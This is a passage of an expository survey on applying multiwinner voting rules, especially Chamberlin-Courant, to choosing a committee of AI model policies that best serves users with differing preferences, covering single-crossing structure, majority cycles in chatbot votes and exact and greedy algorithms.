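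*Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* (Sonar, Suri and Xue, 2022) studies the worst-off version of the rule, which minimises the worst rank that any voter gives their favourite committee member. The paper proves this version NP-hard in two or more dimensions by encoding a logic puzzle as points that are both voters and candidates. Each true-or-false variable becomes a cluster of four points, and the committee has room for only one member from each cluster. Choosing the top point sets the variable to "true", and choosing the bottom one sets it to "false". Further clusters carry this choice across the plane to a voter for each clause. This voter has one of their top four candidates on the committee only if the clause is satisfied.

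Sonar and colleagues also showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the best worst-case rank. But in the plane, a polynomial-time algorithm can match the worst-case rank of the best committee of k if it can add a fixed percentage of extra members, however small. In three or more dimensions, their guarantee needs a committee larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

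All these proofs use specially constructed inputs, and a developer's pool may be much easier. *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* (2019) uses integer linear programming, a general method for optimising over whole-number choices, to find winning Chamberlin-Courant committees in simulated elections where voters and candidates are points in a plane. It also suggests that such points describe political preferences well but are much less useful for tastes in films.

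### Models on a single dial

Restricting the models can make the problem easy for any number of values. In the extreme case, the models' scores all lie on one straight line, as they would if every step from one model to the next changed the values in the same proportions. All the pairwise boundaries then coincide, so users who aren't indifferent have one of two opposite rankings. A committee of the two models at the ends of the line therefore includes everyone's favourite.

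A more realistic pool comes from varying a single property, such as how readily a model refuses risky requests. These changes usually have diminishing returns. The first relaxation of a very strict model makes it much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, while the last relaxation adds little help and a lot of harm. The table shows five settings, with a third value, tact, that is highest in the middle.

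| Value | Strictest | Strict | Medium | Loose | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Harmlessness | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Tact | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Each row is concave, which means its gains shrink or its losses grow from each step to the next. A sum of concave functions with non-negative weights is also concave, so it can't fall and then rise. Every user's preferences are therefore single-peaked along the dial, however many values there are and however users weigh them. For example, a user with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 2.9, 5.6, 7.0, 7.1 and 5.9 from the five settings, with the peak at "loose".

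The algorithm for single-peaked preferences then finds the best committee. It needs only each user's satisfaction with each setting, not the values or the weights.

The three models in the cycle can't fit on such a dial. Each scores lowest of the three on one of the values, so whichever model we put in the middle, the score on that value would fall and then rise along the dial.

A user's overall preference can have two peaks even if each of their values has only one. Suppose three settings score 10, 1 and 0 on one value, and 0, 1 and 10 on another. A user who weighs the values equally gets averages of 5, 1 and 5, and likes the middle setting least, because most of the change in each value comes in a single step. Some values are also highest at both extremes. A model that always refuses and one that never refuses are both more predictable than one that decides case by case, so a user who cares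 mainly about predictability could have a peak at each end. Negative weights cause the same problem. If tact is highest at the medium setting, a user who dislikes tact and cares about nothing else would like that setting least.

Adding a second dimension usually makes the problem hard again. In the grid example, each user's satisfaction is concave in both coordinates, but finding the best committee is still NP-hard.

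### Rewards that are not weighted sums

These results also apply when a user's satisfaction isn't a weighted sum, as long as it produces the same ranking as one. Kartik and Kleiner give the example of a formula from economics that raises each score to a fixed power, adds the results with weights, and raises the total to another power. If we treat the scores raised to the fixed power as the models' scores, the total is a weighted sum, and the final power doesn't change the ranking. With two values and non-negative weights, such preferences are still single-crossing.

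This reasoning fails when models respond randomly, because satisfaction with a policy is then an average over its possible responses. Suppose a user's satisfaction with a response is the square of its weighted score, so excellent responses count for much more than good ones. Policy P always gives responses that score 6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so every user's satisfaction is 36. Half of policy Q's responses score 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the other half score the reverse. Users who care about only one value get an average of 50 from Q, while a user who weighs both equally gets 25. Users at both ends prefer Q and those in the middle prefer P, so the order of P and Q swaps twice as the weight shifts from one value to the other.

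Kartik and Kleiner studied preferences in which, for any two options, the supporters of each form a convex region, even when the options are random mixtures. They proved that, under some technical conditions, either users effectively differ along a single dimension, or their satisfaction is equivalent to a weighted sum plus a fixed score for each option. The fixed score acts as an extra value with the same weight for everyone. Since a chatbot's policy is a random mixture of responses, the weighted sum is close to the only many-valued model that keeps these regions convex.

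Some non-linear rewards become weighted sums if we add more values. If h is the helpfulness score of a response, g is its harmlessness score and t is the weight on helpfulness, the squared satisfaction is

(th + (1 − t)g)² = t²h² + 2t(1 − t)hg + (1 − t)²g².

This is a weighted sum of three scores, h², hg and g², and its average over responses is the same weighted sum of their averages. As t varies, the three weights trace a convex curve, so any two policies swap order at most twice and the two-crossing algorithm still works. Other polynomials expand the same way, but higher powers allow more swaps.

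### Weights that change with the prompt

Users may also weigh values differently from one prompt to another. If everyone cares twice as much about harmlessness on medical questions, we can double the harmlessness scores on those questions and keep each user's weights fixed. This rescaling doesn't work when the change differs between users. In the next example, half of each user's prompts are about code and half are about health.

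| Model | Code: helpfulness | Code: harmlessness | Health: helpfulness | Health: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A programmer who wants helpful code and cautious health advice adds the first and last columns. This gives models A, B and C totals of 13, 11 and 8, so the programmer ranks them ABC. A nurse who wants cautious code and detailed health advice gets 9, 13 and 11, and ranks them BCA. A user who wants caution on both gets 10, 9 and 11, and ranks them CAB. The three users form a majority cycle even though there are only two values and no negative weights, because a value that applies to two topics acts like two separate values.

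Cycles don't arise if users' weights on the two topics lie on a straight line. For example, every user might put 0.2 less weight on helpfulness for health than for code. One number then still describes each user, and their preferences are single-crossing.

When satisfaction isn't a weighted sum, averaging over prompts can break single-crossing even if it holds on every prompt. Suppose three users, in order along a line, prefer a to b by −1, −4 and 1 on code and by 2, 1 and 1 on health. The sign changes once on code and never on health, but the totals are 1, −3 and 2, so it changes twice overall. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) cites a theorem of Quah and Strulovici that gives the exact condition for every weighted average to remain single-crossing. Roughly, when users prefer a on one topic and b on another, their preference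 for b must shrink relative to their preference for a as we move along the line towards a's supporters. In this example, it grows from half as large to four times as large between the first two users.

A developer who can send prompts on different topics to different models can avoid averaging. With two values and non-negative weights, preferences are single-crossing within each topic, so the algorithm for a line can choose one committee for code and another for health. It also gives the best score for every committee size up to k, and the developer can use these scores to divide a limited number of models between the topics. If one model could serve both topics, a shared committee might do better with the same number of models, but finding the best shared committee means dealing with the cycles again.

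## Whether people's preferences over AI behaviour have this structure

No published study appears to have tested whether users' preferences over AI behaviour are single-crossing, or whether they form a Condorcet domain. A test needs many people's preferences over the same candidates, and the obvious datasets, PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, are too sparse for that. In PRISM, each conversation opens with up to four answers from a pool of 21 models. Bose and colleagues kept only the 1,286 participants with at least six conversations, who averaged seven each. Seven opening rounds cover at most 42 of the 210 pairs of models. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people who compared the same two models still judged different answers.

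Very sparse data can't rule out single-crossing preferences. If each person judges only one pair of models, any set of votes is consistent with them. Given any ranking of all the models, each person's answer agrees with either that ranking or its reverse, and a population with only those two rankings is single-crossing.

To learn more from such votes, we have to assume that the people who judged each pair are a fair sample of the same population. A majority cycle would then rule out preferences that are single-crossing on a line or on any other median graph. Finding no cycle would show much less, because a large group of like-minded users can outvote the people whose rankings don't fit the structure.

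### Cycles in votes between chatbots

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) comes closest to a test for cycles. It starts from 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, drops ties and keeps the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Under a Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add: if A beats B with log-odds of 1 (a 73% win rate) and B beats C with log-odds of 1, A must beat C with log-odds of 2 (88%). The study found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was "cyclic", meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model with the same sample sizes, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

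So the votes don't quite fit one score per model, but votes can have a cyclic share without a majority cycle. In the example, if A beat C with log-odds of only 1.2, the cyclic share would be about 6%, higher than in the Arena data, but majorities would still rank the models A, B, C. The misfit is also small. After allowing for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss.

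A larger study suggests a cause that doesn't involve cycles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. For two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. In the study's fitted statistical model, relatedness widens the gap between two scores but never reverses it, so the higher-scoring model always wins the majority and no cycle can arise. Bakshi and colleagues also report that statistical models that allow cycles predict new votes hardly any better.

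Results from smaller samples look less consistent. In the Arena data used by *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but the results did not form a complete ranking. Unless some pairs tied exactly, there must be a cycle among the other models. Chance can easily produce a cycle when contests are close.

Strong majority cycles between whole chatbots therefore seem uncommon, but this is only weak evidence that a developer's users have single-crossing preferences. Arena's models differ greatly in ability, and nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. A developer choosing a committee would compare models of similar ability that behave differently, and users are most likely to disagree about those.

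A cycle in Arena votes also would not prove that users disagree. Suppose all users rank three models A > B > C on code and C > A > B on writing. If they mostly compare B with C on code and A with C on writing, majorities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though all users have the same preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* describes a similar risk in pooling votes across prompts and annotators.

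Cycles are easy to find when measurements are treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) did this with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, ranking models by metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three metrics, out of six in total, produced a majority cycle. The search had many chances to find one, because it tried all 20 sets of three metrics and looked for a cycle among any three models. Still, the result shows that real models can have the pattern of strengths behind the three-value cycle. Whether users produce such a cycle depends on how differently they weigh those strengths, and few people choose a chatbot by its running time alone.

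### What the theorem on cycles assumes

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, grows. They also proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability that some response beats every other by majority falls like 1/√n with three labelers and almost like 1/n with a large panel.

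These results depend on how people's rankings arise. Liu and colleagues use a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a labeler fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. If the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely. Three labelers can then rank three responses in 216 possible combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) form a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so we should expect between six and seven to be cyclic. The theorem extends this reasoning to unequal weights.

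A Luce model gives every ranking some chance of occurring, while single-crossing preferences allow at most 46 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten models. Assuming a Luce model therefore excludes the single-crossing structure. It also leaves out lasting differences between people, since all labelers draw their rankings from the same distribution and differ only by chance. A person's tastes are probably correlated, so that someone who likes blunt feedback on a story also likes it on code. The theorem shows what to expect if preferences vary almost at random, but not whether they do.

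Other papers on alignment also use cycles without measuring them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses three imaginary people whose rankings of three colours together form a cycle to show how different training methods respond.

### How many dimensions preferences have

If tastes varied along a single dimension, preferences could be single-crossing regardless of the theorem about random rankings. Studies of what people want from chatbots usually find more than one dimension, though not many.

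Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest why voters made their choices in 18,319 Arena comparisons. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which the researchers grouped into 230 categories. Only 21 categories appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons, but these covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and conciseness in 15%. The researchers then asked 50 people to pick likely reasons from a list for 20 comparisons each. Participants chose "other reason" 8.35% of the time, and the paper's claim that the categories cover over 90% of human preferences is based on this figure.

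Those 50 people were explaining strangers' choices, not their own. More importantly, a list of common reasons doesn't tell us how people differ. If everyone weighed the 21 categories in the same way, they would all rank the models the same way, and if the weights varied freely, users could rank ten models in any order. Choosing between the models does involve trade-offs. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked them on conciseness alone, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the best overall, came third.

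Low-rank reward models address differences between people more directly, because they estimate each user's weights on a shared set of basis functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) varied the number of basis functions on PRISM, with 40 samples per user, and found little improvement beyond six. Bose and colleagues reported that their method, LoRe, predicted 71.0% of PRISM comparisons correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. That gap is not reliable evidence of personal differences, because Eldagla and colleagues traced LoRe's high accuracy to the formatting error in its released code.

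After correcting the error, Eldagla and colleagues fitted their own method to Community Alignment with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis functions. It beat a general-purpose reward model by about three percentage points at every size, and the whole gain came from the shared part. The personal part added nothing, even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each. The six functions in the PRISM study may therefore have done more to improve the model of the average user than to capture disagreement between users.

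If users in the PRISM data were strongly divided, Eldagla and colleagues would probably have detected it. When they altered the data so that two groups of users wanted opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even though each user still had only a few comparisons. They could still have missed weaker divisions.

The best sign that preferences really differ from person to person comes from older data on summaries of Reddit posts, in which 40 paid annotators made about 4,000 comparisons each. LoRe predicted their choices correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for a single reward model, depending on how much training data each annotator contributed. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so it is unclear whether the result would hold up under the same checks.

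Even a reliable finding of six dimensions would fall far short of what the line algorithm requires. If users' weights on six basis functions sum to one, five of them are free to vary, and ten models can appear in up to 342,964 different orders, compared with 46 on a line. Even with only two free weights, cycles can occur and finding the best committee is NP-hard. Being low-dimensional makes preferences easy to learn, but it is a much weaker property than being single-crossing.

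Good predictions from a one-dimensional model wouldn't show that preferences are single-crossing either. Eldagla and colleagues needed only one basis function to reach 89% accuracy on simulated users whose tastes varied over ten concepts, and accuracy levelled off by four functions. Most comparisons are easy to predict from a user's main leaning, but the rest can still break the single-crossing order.

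A more informative test would start with a reward shared by all users and add one personal direction, scaled up or down for each user. The users' weights then lie on a straight line, so their preferences are single-crossing. If adding a second personal direction improved predictions on new comparisons, that would be evidence that the weights do not lie on a line.

### How noise creates and hides cycles

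People make mistakes and change their minds, so even a population with perfectly single-crossing tastes would give answers that look disorderly. Suppose someone has a clear ranking of three models but answers each comparison wrongly with probability p. Their three answers form a cycle if they get only the comparison between their best and worst models wrong, or if they get only the other two wrong. The total probability is

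p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p).

With an error rate of 20% per comparison, we should expect 16% of triples to look cyclic for a user whose tastes contain no cycle. Among ten models, that is about 19 of the 120 triples.

Errors also break the structure between users. For example, three users may all prefer six models in the order abcdef, but one mistakenly swaps a and b, another c and d, and the third e and f. Each then disagrees with the other two about the pair they swapped, which is one of the two patterns that single-crossing forbids, even though their true rankings are identical. In a sample of a thousand users, some such accident is almost certain.

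Missing answers have the opposite effect. If three users hold the rankings abc, bca and cab but the developer never asks them to compare a with c, the remaining answers fit a line even though the full rankings form a cycle. Models that fill in missing answers can also hide a cycle. A fitted reward model with one shared direction gives every user the same ranking, so its output is single-crossing whatever the users think. A developer who ran the recognition algorithm on a table of fitted rewards might only be testing the reward model's assumptions.

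### Measuring the distance from single-crossing

A single error can make a profile fail, so it is more useful to ask how far the profile is from having the structure. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, measure this distance by the fewest voters, or the fewest candidates, that must be deleted to give the profile the structure. The table shows how hard each number is to compute. They call profiles that form a Condorcet domain "value-restricted".

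| Structure | Fewest voters to delete | Fewest candidates to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Single-peaked | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Condorcet domain | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Group-separable | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For single-crossing preferences, finding the fewest users to delete is easy because it amounts to finding a longest path. The developer picks one user to stand at the left end of the line and, for every other user, lists the pairs of models on which the two disagree. Pairs never swap back along a single-crossing line, so each user's list must contain the previous user's list. The developer therefore draws an arrow from one user to another whenever the first user's list is contained in the second's. Users with identical rankings count as one point with a larger weight. The longest chain of arrows is the largest group that fits on a line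 with that starting point, and the developer can repeat the search with every user as the start. For 1,000 users and 20 models, this takes about 2 × 10¹¹ simple steps, or three minutes at a billion steps a second.

Finding the fewest candidates to delete so that preferences become single-crossing is NP-hard, but a pool of 20 has only about a million subsets, and testing them all takes around a minute. However, a model that breaks the structure may also be some users' favourite.

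If a developer chooses the best committee for the users who remain, each deleted user can lower total satisfaction by at most the full range of the satisfaction scale, compared with the best committee for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 10, deleting 5% of users therefore lowers average satisfaction across all users by at most half a point.

Small pools make preferences look closer to single-crossing than they are. The six possible rankings of three models form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap, and any four consecutive rankings are single-crossing. There are six ways to choose the four, and each ranking is left out of two of them, so on average a choice leaves out a third of the users. The best choice is at least as good as this average, so at least two thirds of users fit on a line even if everyone ranks the three models at random. The evenly spread population from the three-value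 example has a majority cycle, yet it too needs only a third of its users deleted. With six models, a line holds at most 16 of the 720 rankings, so any particular line would fit only about 22 of 1,000 random users.

Another measure of distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to make everyone's rankings fit. This penalises a user with one mistake less than deletion does, but it is harder to compute. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for single-crossing preferences whose running time grows like 9^k, where k is the total number of swaps. If 100 users need one swap each, the algorithm is too slow to run. The paper also shows that, when the number of candidates is fixed, the time grows only in proportion to the number of voters, though it rises very steeply with the number of candidates.

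### Random rankings and real elections

Some structures leave people much more room to differ than others. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) measure this for a domain, the set of rankings a structure allows. They draw a ranking at random and count the swaps needed to reach the nearest ranking in the domain. They divide the average count by the number of pairs of candidates, double it and subtract the result from one. A domain with a single ranking scores 0, and the set of all rankings scores 1. Three candidate models can be ranked in six ways, and a single-crossing domain of four rankings leaves out two, each one swap away. The average over all six is a third of a swap. Since there are three pairs of models, the score is 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78.

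They calculated this score for all 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains with six candidates, counting domains that differ only in the candidates' names as one. (A domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would allow a majority cycle.) The group-separable domain built from a long chain of choices scored highest. Earlier work by members of the same team showed that this domain always scores at least one half. With eight candidates, a random ranking is therefore on average at most seven swaps from the domain, out of a possible 28. Single-peaked and single-crossing domains are noticeably further from random rankings.

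This is awkward for a developer, because the long chain is the group-separable domain on which finding the best committee remains NP-hard. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* found a similar pattern in simulated elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. Fewer than five swaps per voter always made the preferences group-separable, even when the original votes were random, but the less structure an election had originally, the more often the long chain was the closest fit. Small changes to the votes can also change the result. In some types of election, an original winner still won only a little more than half the time after the swaps, under common single-winner rules.

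Random rankings are a poor guide to users, whose tastes are surely correlated, so real elections are a useful comparison. Bredereck and colleagues write that these are almost never single-crossing, single-peaked, group-separable or value-restricted. They attribute this to "maverick" voters, whose preferences follow something other than the main line of disagreement, such as religion. They also cite Sui and colleagues, who studied two real datasets that were far from single-peaked in one dimension but nearly single-peaked in two.

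Majority cycles, however, seem to be uncommon. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that most elections in a large collection had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other by majority. The collection includes rankings of cities as well as political contests, and the results of different voting rules differed most for the cities. A Condorcet winner doesn't rule out a cycle among the other candidates, and one can exist even when the voters' rankings share no structure.

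If users of AI resemble voters, we should expect a typical sample of them to have a clear majority favourite and to fail the exact test for single-crossing. It is much harder to guess whether the sample would come close to passing, especially when the models differ mainly in one respect, such as caution.

### A test that a developer could run

The missing evidence would not be very expensive to collect. A developer could start with six policies of similar ability that it might really release. They should differ in at least two ways, such as caution and tone, because policies that differ in only one way would make the test too easy to pass. The prompts should be ones on which the policies behave differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, dealt with a similar problem. It compared ordinary sampling of candidate responses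 with a method that deliberately makes the responses differ. It used a language model to judge whether responses leaned towards traditional or secular values, and the model agreed with hand labels on 85.8% of test comparisons.

About 1,000 users, sampled to match the product's user base, would each compare all 15 pairs of policies on the same 15 prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which response. That makes 225 comparisons per user, the same as the median in the Community Alignment sample used by Eldagla and colleagues. Each user would also repeat 25 of these comparisons to measure errors. A user with a 10% error rate would give the same answer twice about 82% of the time. The study would need about 250,000 judgments in total.

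A user counts as preferring whichever of two policies they choose on most of the 15 prompts. If they prefer one policy's responses 80% of the time, the majority choice is wrong in fewer than one case in 200. At 65%, it is wrong in about 11% of cases. The developer can then check all 720 possible rankings, give each user the one that contradicts the fewest of their 15 pairwise preferences, and calculate the smallest share of users to delete.

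That share means little until the developer knows what noise alone would produce. One comparison uses simulated users who do fit on a line. The developer assigns each real user the nearest ranking on the best line, adds errors at the measured rate, and repeats the whole analysis many times. The other comparison shuffles the answers to each pair among the users, which keeps the size of every majority but removes any connection between a person's answers to different pairs.

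Preferences would count as close to single-crossing if the real share fell within the range of the simulated line and well below that of the shuffled answers. The order of users should also hold up on new data, so a line fitted to half the prompts should predict each user's choices on the other half as well as a model with two or more personal dimensions does. A population that agrees about nearly everything could pass the noise test trivially, so the developer should also check on the second half that two policies serve users better than one, since otherwise there is no reason to keep a committee.

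A larger share than the simulated line ever produces would count against the structure, as would a majority cycle that appears in both halves of the prompts. With 1,000 users, the standard error of a majority is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 56% majorities in the three-value example would be easy to distinguish from 50% if users answered without errors. Errors would pull those majorities closer to 50%.

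With six policies, there are only 15 possible pairs and 20 possible sets of three, so the developer can score every committee of either size and find the best one. It can then run the line algorithm on the fitted order of users and compare the resulting committee's score with the best score. A small gap would mean that the algorithm works well enough for this pool even if the preferences are not exactly single-crossing.

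If preferences over these six policies failed the test, preferences over any larger pool containing them would fail too, since removing candidates never breaks the single-crossing property. Passing would not guarantee the same result for a larger pool, so the developer would have to repeat the test with other sets of six, and again whenever it adds a policy that differs from the rest in a new respect.

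## Choosing from a finite pool when the structure is missing

If users' preferences are not single-crossing, no known algorithm finds the best committee quickly for every possible pool. This rarely matters for the pools a developer is likely to have, because a computer can try every committee. The table shows how long this takes for 1,000 users on a computer that looks up a billion satisfaction scores a second.

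| Candidates | Committee size | Number of committees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | 3 milliseconds |
| 20 | 10 | 184,756 | 2 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 7 | 16 billion | 31 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 17 trillion | 5.5 years |

The work splits evenly between machines, so 1,000 processors would finish the last row's search in two days. Collecting the scores is likely to cost more than searching them, since a table for 100 policies could need three million user ratings.

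### Exact answers for larger pools

A developer can often shrink the problem first. If every user likes model d at least as much as model c, the developer can drop c. Users with the same ranking have the same favourite in every committee, so the developer can add their scores together and treat them as one voter.

If only a few different rankings remain, dividing them into groups is easier than searching through committees. For each set of rankings, a dynamic program finds the best way to serve that set with one model, then two, and so on. To add a model, it tries every way of splitting off a group for that model to serve. Each ranking is then in the new group, in an earlier group or outside the set, so r rankings take about 3^r steps per committee member, or about 14 million for 15 rankings. The number of candidates hardly matters, because the program needs to find the best model for each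 group only once.

For larger problems, the usual tool is an integer program, which describes the choice by variables and linear constraints and leaves the search to general-purpose software. Let y(c) be 1 if candidate c is on the committee and 0 if not, and let x(v, c) be 1 if c serves voter v. The program is:

maximise Σᵥ Σ_c s(v, c) · x(v, c), subject to

- Σ_c y(c) = k
- Σ_c x(v, c) = 1 for every voter v
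- 0 ≤ x(v, c) ≤ y(c) for every voter v and candidate c
- y(c) is 0 or 1 for every candidate c.

The third line prevents a model from serving anyone unless it is on the committee. Only the y variables have to be whole numbers, because once they are, it is optimal to assign each voter entirely to their favourite committee member. With 1,000 users and 100 candidates, there are 100,000 x variables but only 100 yes-or-no decisions. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX as the most common way to compute NP-hard approval-based rules.

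A solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, so it can put half a model on the committee. This easier problem, the linear relaxation, gives an upper limit on the best score. Suppose a developer can keep three of six models and has six users. The first three users approve of models a and b, b and c, and c and a, respectively. The other three approve of d and e, e and f, and f and d. Taking half of each model fills the three places and satisfies all six users, so the limit is 6.

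The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with a on the committee and one without. The relaxation gives 5.5 in both cases, and a real committee satisfies a whole number of users, so no committee can satisfy more than five. The committee of a, b and d satisfies five, so it is optimal and the search ends. Harder problems can need exponentially many splits, but a developer who stops early still has a committee, and an upper limit that shows how much more satisfaction another committee could give.

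Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, gives a different program that can be solved quickly whenever preferences are single-peaked. Its variable x(v, r) is 1 if the committee includes one of voter v's top r candidates. x(v, r) can't exceed the number of committee members among those r candidates, and its weight in the total is the satisfaction that v loses by dropping from rank r to rank r + 1. When preferences are single-peaked, every voter's top r candidates are consecutive on the line. Peters proved that the relaxation then has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so a solver can finish at its first step without being given the candidates' order. If preferences are not single-peaked, the program is still correct but may take longer to solve. The proof doesn't cover preferences that are single-crossing but not single-peaked.

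### The greedy algorithm

A much simpler method adds one model at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. Lu and Boutilier proposed this greedy algorithm for the Chamberlin-Courant rule. With 1,000 users, 100 candidates and ten places, it takes about a million steps.

In the five-user example, the greedy algorithm takes B first, for a score of 32.8. It then adds D, which raises the score to 40.2, about 96% of the 42 scored by the best pair, A and D. A third step adds A, which gives the best committee of three.

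The algorithm can't do very badly, because a model's contribution never increases as the committee grows. Adding a model helps a user only if they prefer it to their current favourite member, and the gain is the difference in value between the two. A larger committee gives the user a favourite that is at least as good, so the gain is the same or smaller, whatever the preferences. Single-crossing preferences guarantee a separate kind of diminishing returns, which concerns the best possible score at each committee size.

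Suppose the current committee scores g points less than the best committee of k. Adding all k members of the best committee would raise the score by at least g. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions to the current committee add up to at least g as well, so at least one of them contributes g/k or more. The greedy choice contributes at least as much as that one. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the greedy score is at least

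1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best score. This is 75% for two models, 70% for three and 65% for ten. It never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The worst case can happen when the algorithm picks a compromise model first. Suppose four of eight users approve of a blunt model, the other four approve of a warm one, and two from each group also approve of a mixed one. All three models have four supporters. If the algorithm breaks the tie by picking the mixed model, adding either of the others satisfies only two more users. The pair then satisfies six users, 75% of the eight that the blunt and warm models would satisfy together.

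Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible score for every committee size, even with approval ballots. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Brehm and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result by Manurangsi. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, any algorithm that guarantees more than 63% must, in the worst case, take about as long as checking every committee.

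In practice, it helps to try swapping each member for each outsider until no swap raises the score. In the five-user example, swapping B for A gives the best pair. It also helps to keep several partial committees at each step. If the developer keeps the three best single models (B, C and A), the next step finds A and D.

Swapping also helps when the developer has quotas, such as a rule that at least two models must be small enough to run on a phone. With quotas, the greedy guarantee falls to 50%. Lindeboom and colleagues use a form of local search whose guarantee can get as close to 63% as the developer wants. The search gives extra credit for users who like several members, since those users will still have a representative after the next swap.

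### What a percentage of satisfaction leaves out

A guarantee of 63% is weaker than it sounds. In the five-user example, even the 75% guarantee for two models ensures only 31.5 points, less than B scores alone. The developer can tighten the guarantee by measuring each user's satisfaction relative to their least favourite model, which doesn't change which committee is best. This subtracts 8 points from every committee's score, so the best pair has 34, and the guarantee becomes 25.5 + 8 = 33.5 points on the original scale, still only slightly more than B scores alone.

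*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2013) proves that, for Borda scores, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any fixed percentage of the best satisfaction. But an observation by Oren, cited in the paper, implies that a random committee also does well by this measure. If a developer picks ten of 100 models at random, each user's favourite among the ten ranks about ninth on average. Ninth place earns about 91 of the 99 available points, so the random committee gets about 92% of the maximum. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the paper's best algorithms reached at least 90% of the best satisfaction and usually more. Reaching 90% would not be impressive with Borda scores and a large committee, because a random committee can do the same.

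Differences between committees are easier to see in misrepresentation than in satisfaction. The greedy pair, B and D, has 4% less satisfaction than the best pair, A and D, but 22.5% more misrepresentation (9.8 compared with 8).

No similar guarantee is possible for misrepresentation in general. An algorithm that always stayed within some fixed multiple, such as twice, of the lowest possible misrepresentation would have to find a committee with zero misrepresentation whenever one existed, because any multiple of zero is zero. With approvals, deciding whether such a committee exists includes the exact cover problem as a special case, which is NP-hard.

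Skowron and colleagues extended this result to Borda scores, which count even a second choice as some misrepresentation. In their construction, each voter accepts two groups of candidates, and the groups are so large that a voter with no representative from either gets someone very far down their ranking. They also proved that, if FPT ≠ W[2], no polynomial-time algorithm for the worst-off version of the rule with Borda scores can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best satisfaction. FPT ≠ W[2] is a standard conjecture in complexity theory and a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A developer who cares most about the worst-off user should therefore prefer an integer program to a greedy algorithm.

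### When a few models or users break the line

Some pools are single-crossing only if we ignore differences between similar models. Suppose a developer has trained 100 models, with 20 levels of caution and five tones at each level. Users may disagree about tone in complicated ways, but if everyone cares more about caution than tone, each user ranks the five models at each level next to each other. These five models are called a clone set, even if users order them differently. A profile has single-crossing width at most w if we can divide the models into clone sets of at most w models each so that preferences between the sets are single-crossing.

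Skowron and colleagues adapted the line algorithm to such profiles in their work on single-crossing electorates. Each family serves an unbroken block of users, so the algorithm chooses a block and a subset of the family to serve it. Each user in the block gets their favourite from that subset. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of users, candidates and places, and in 2^w. In the example, each family has 31 non-empty subsets, so the algorithm chooses among 620 subsets instead of 100 single models, but it is still very fast.

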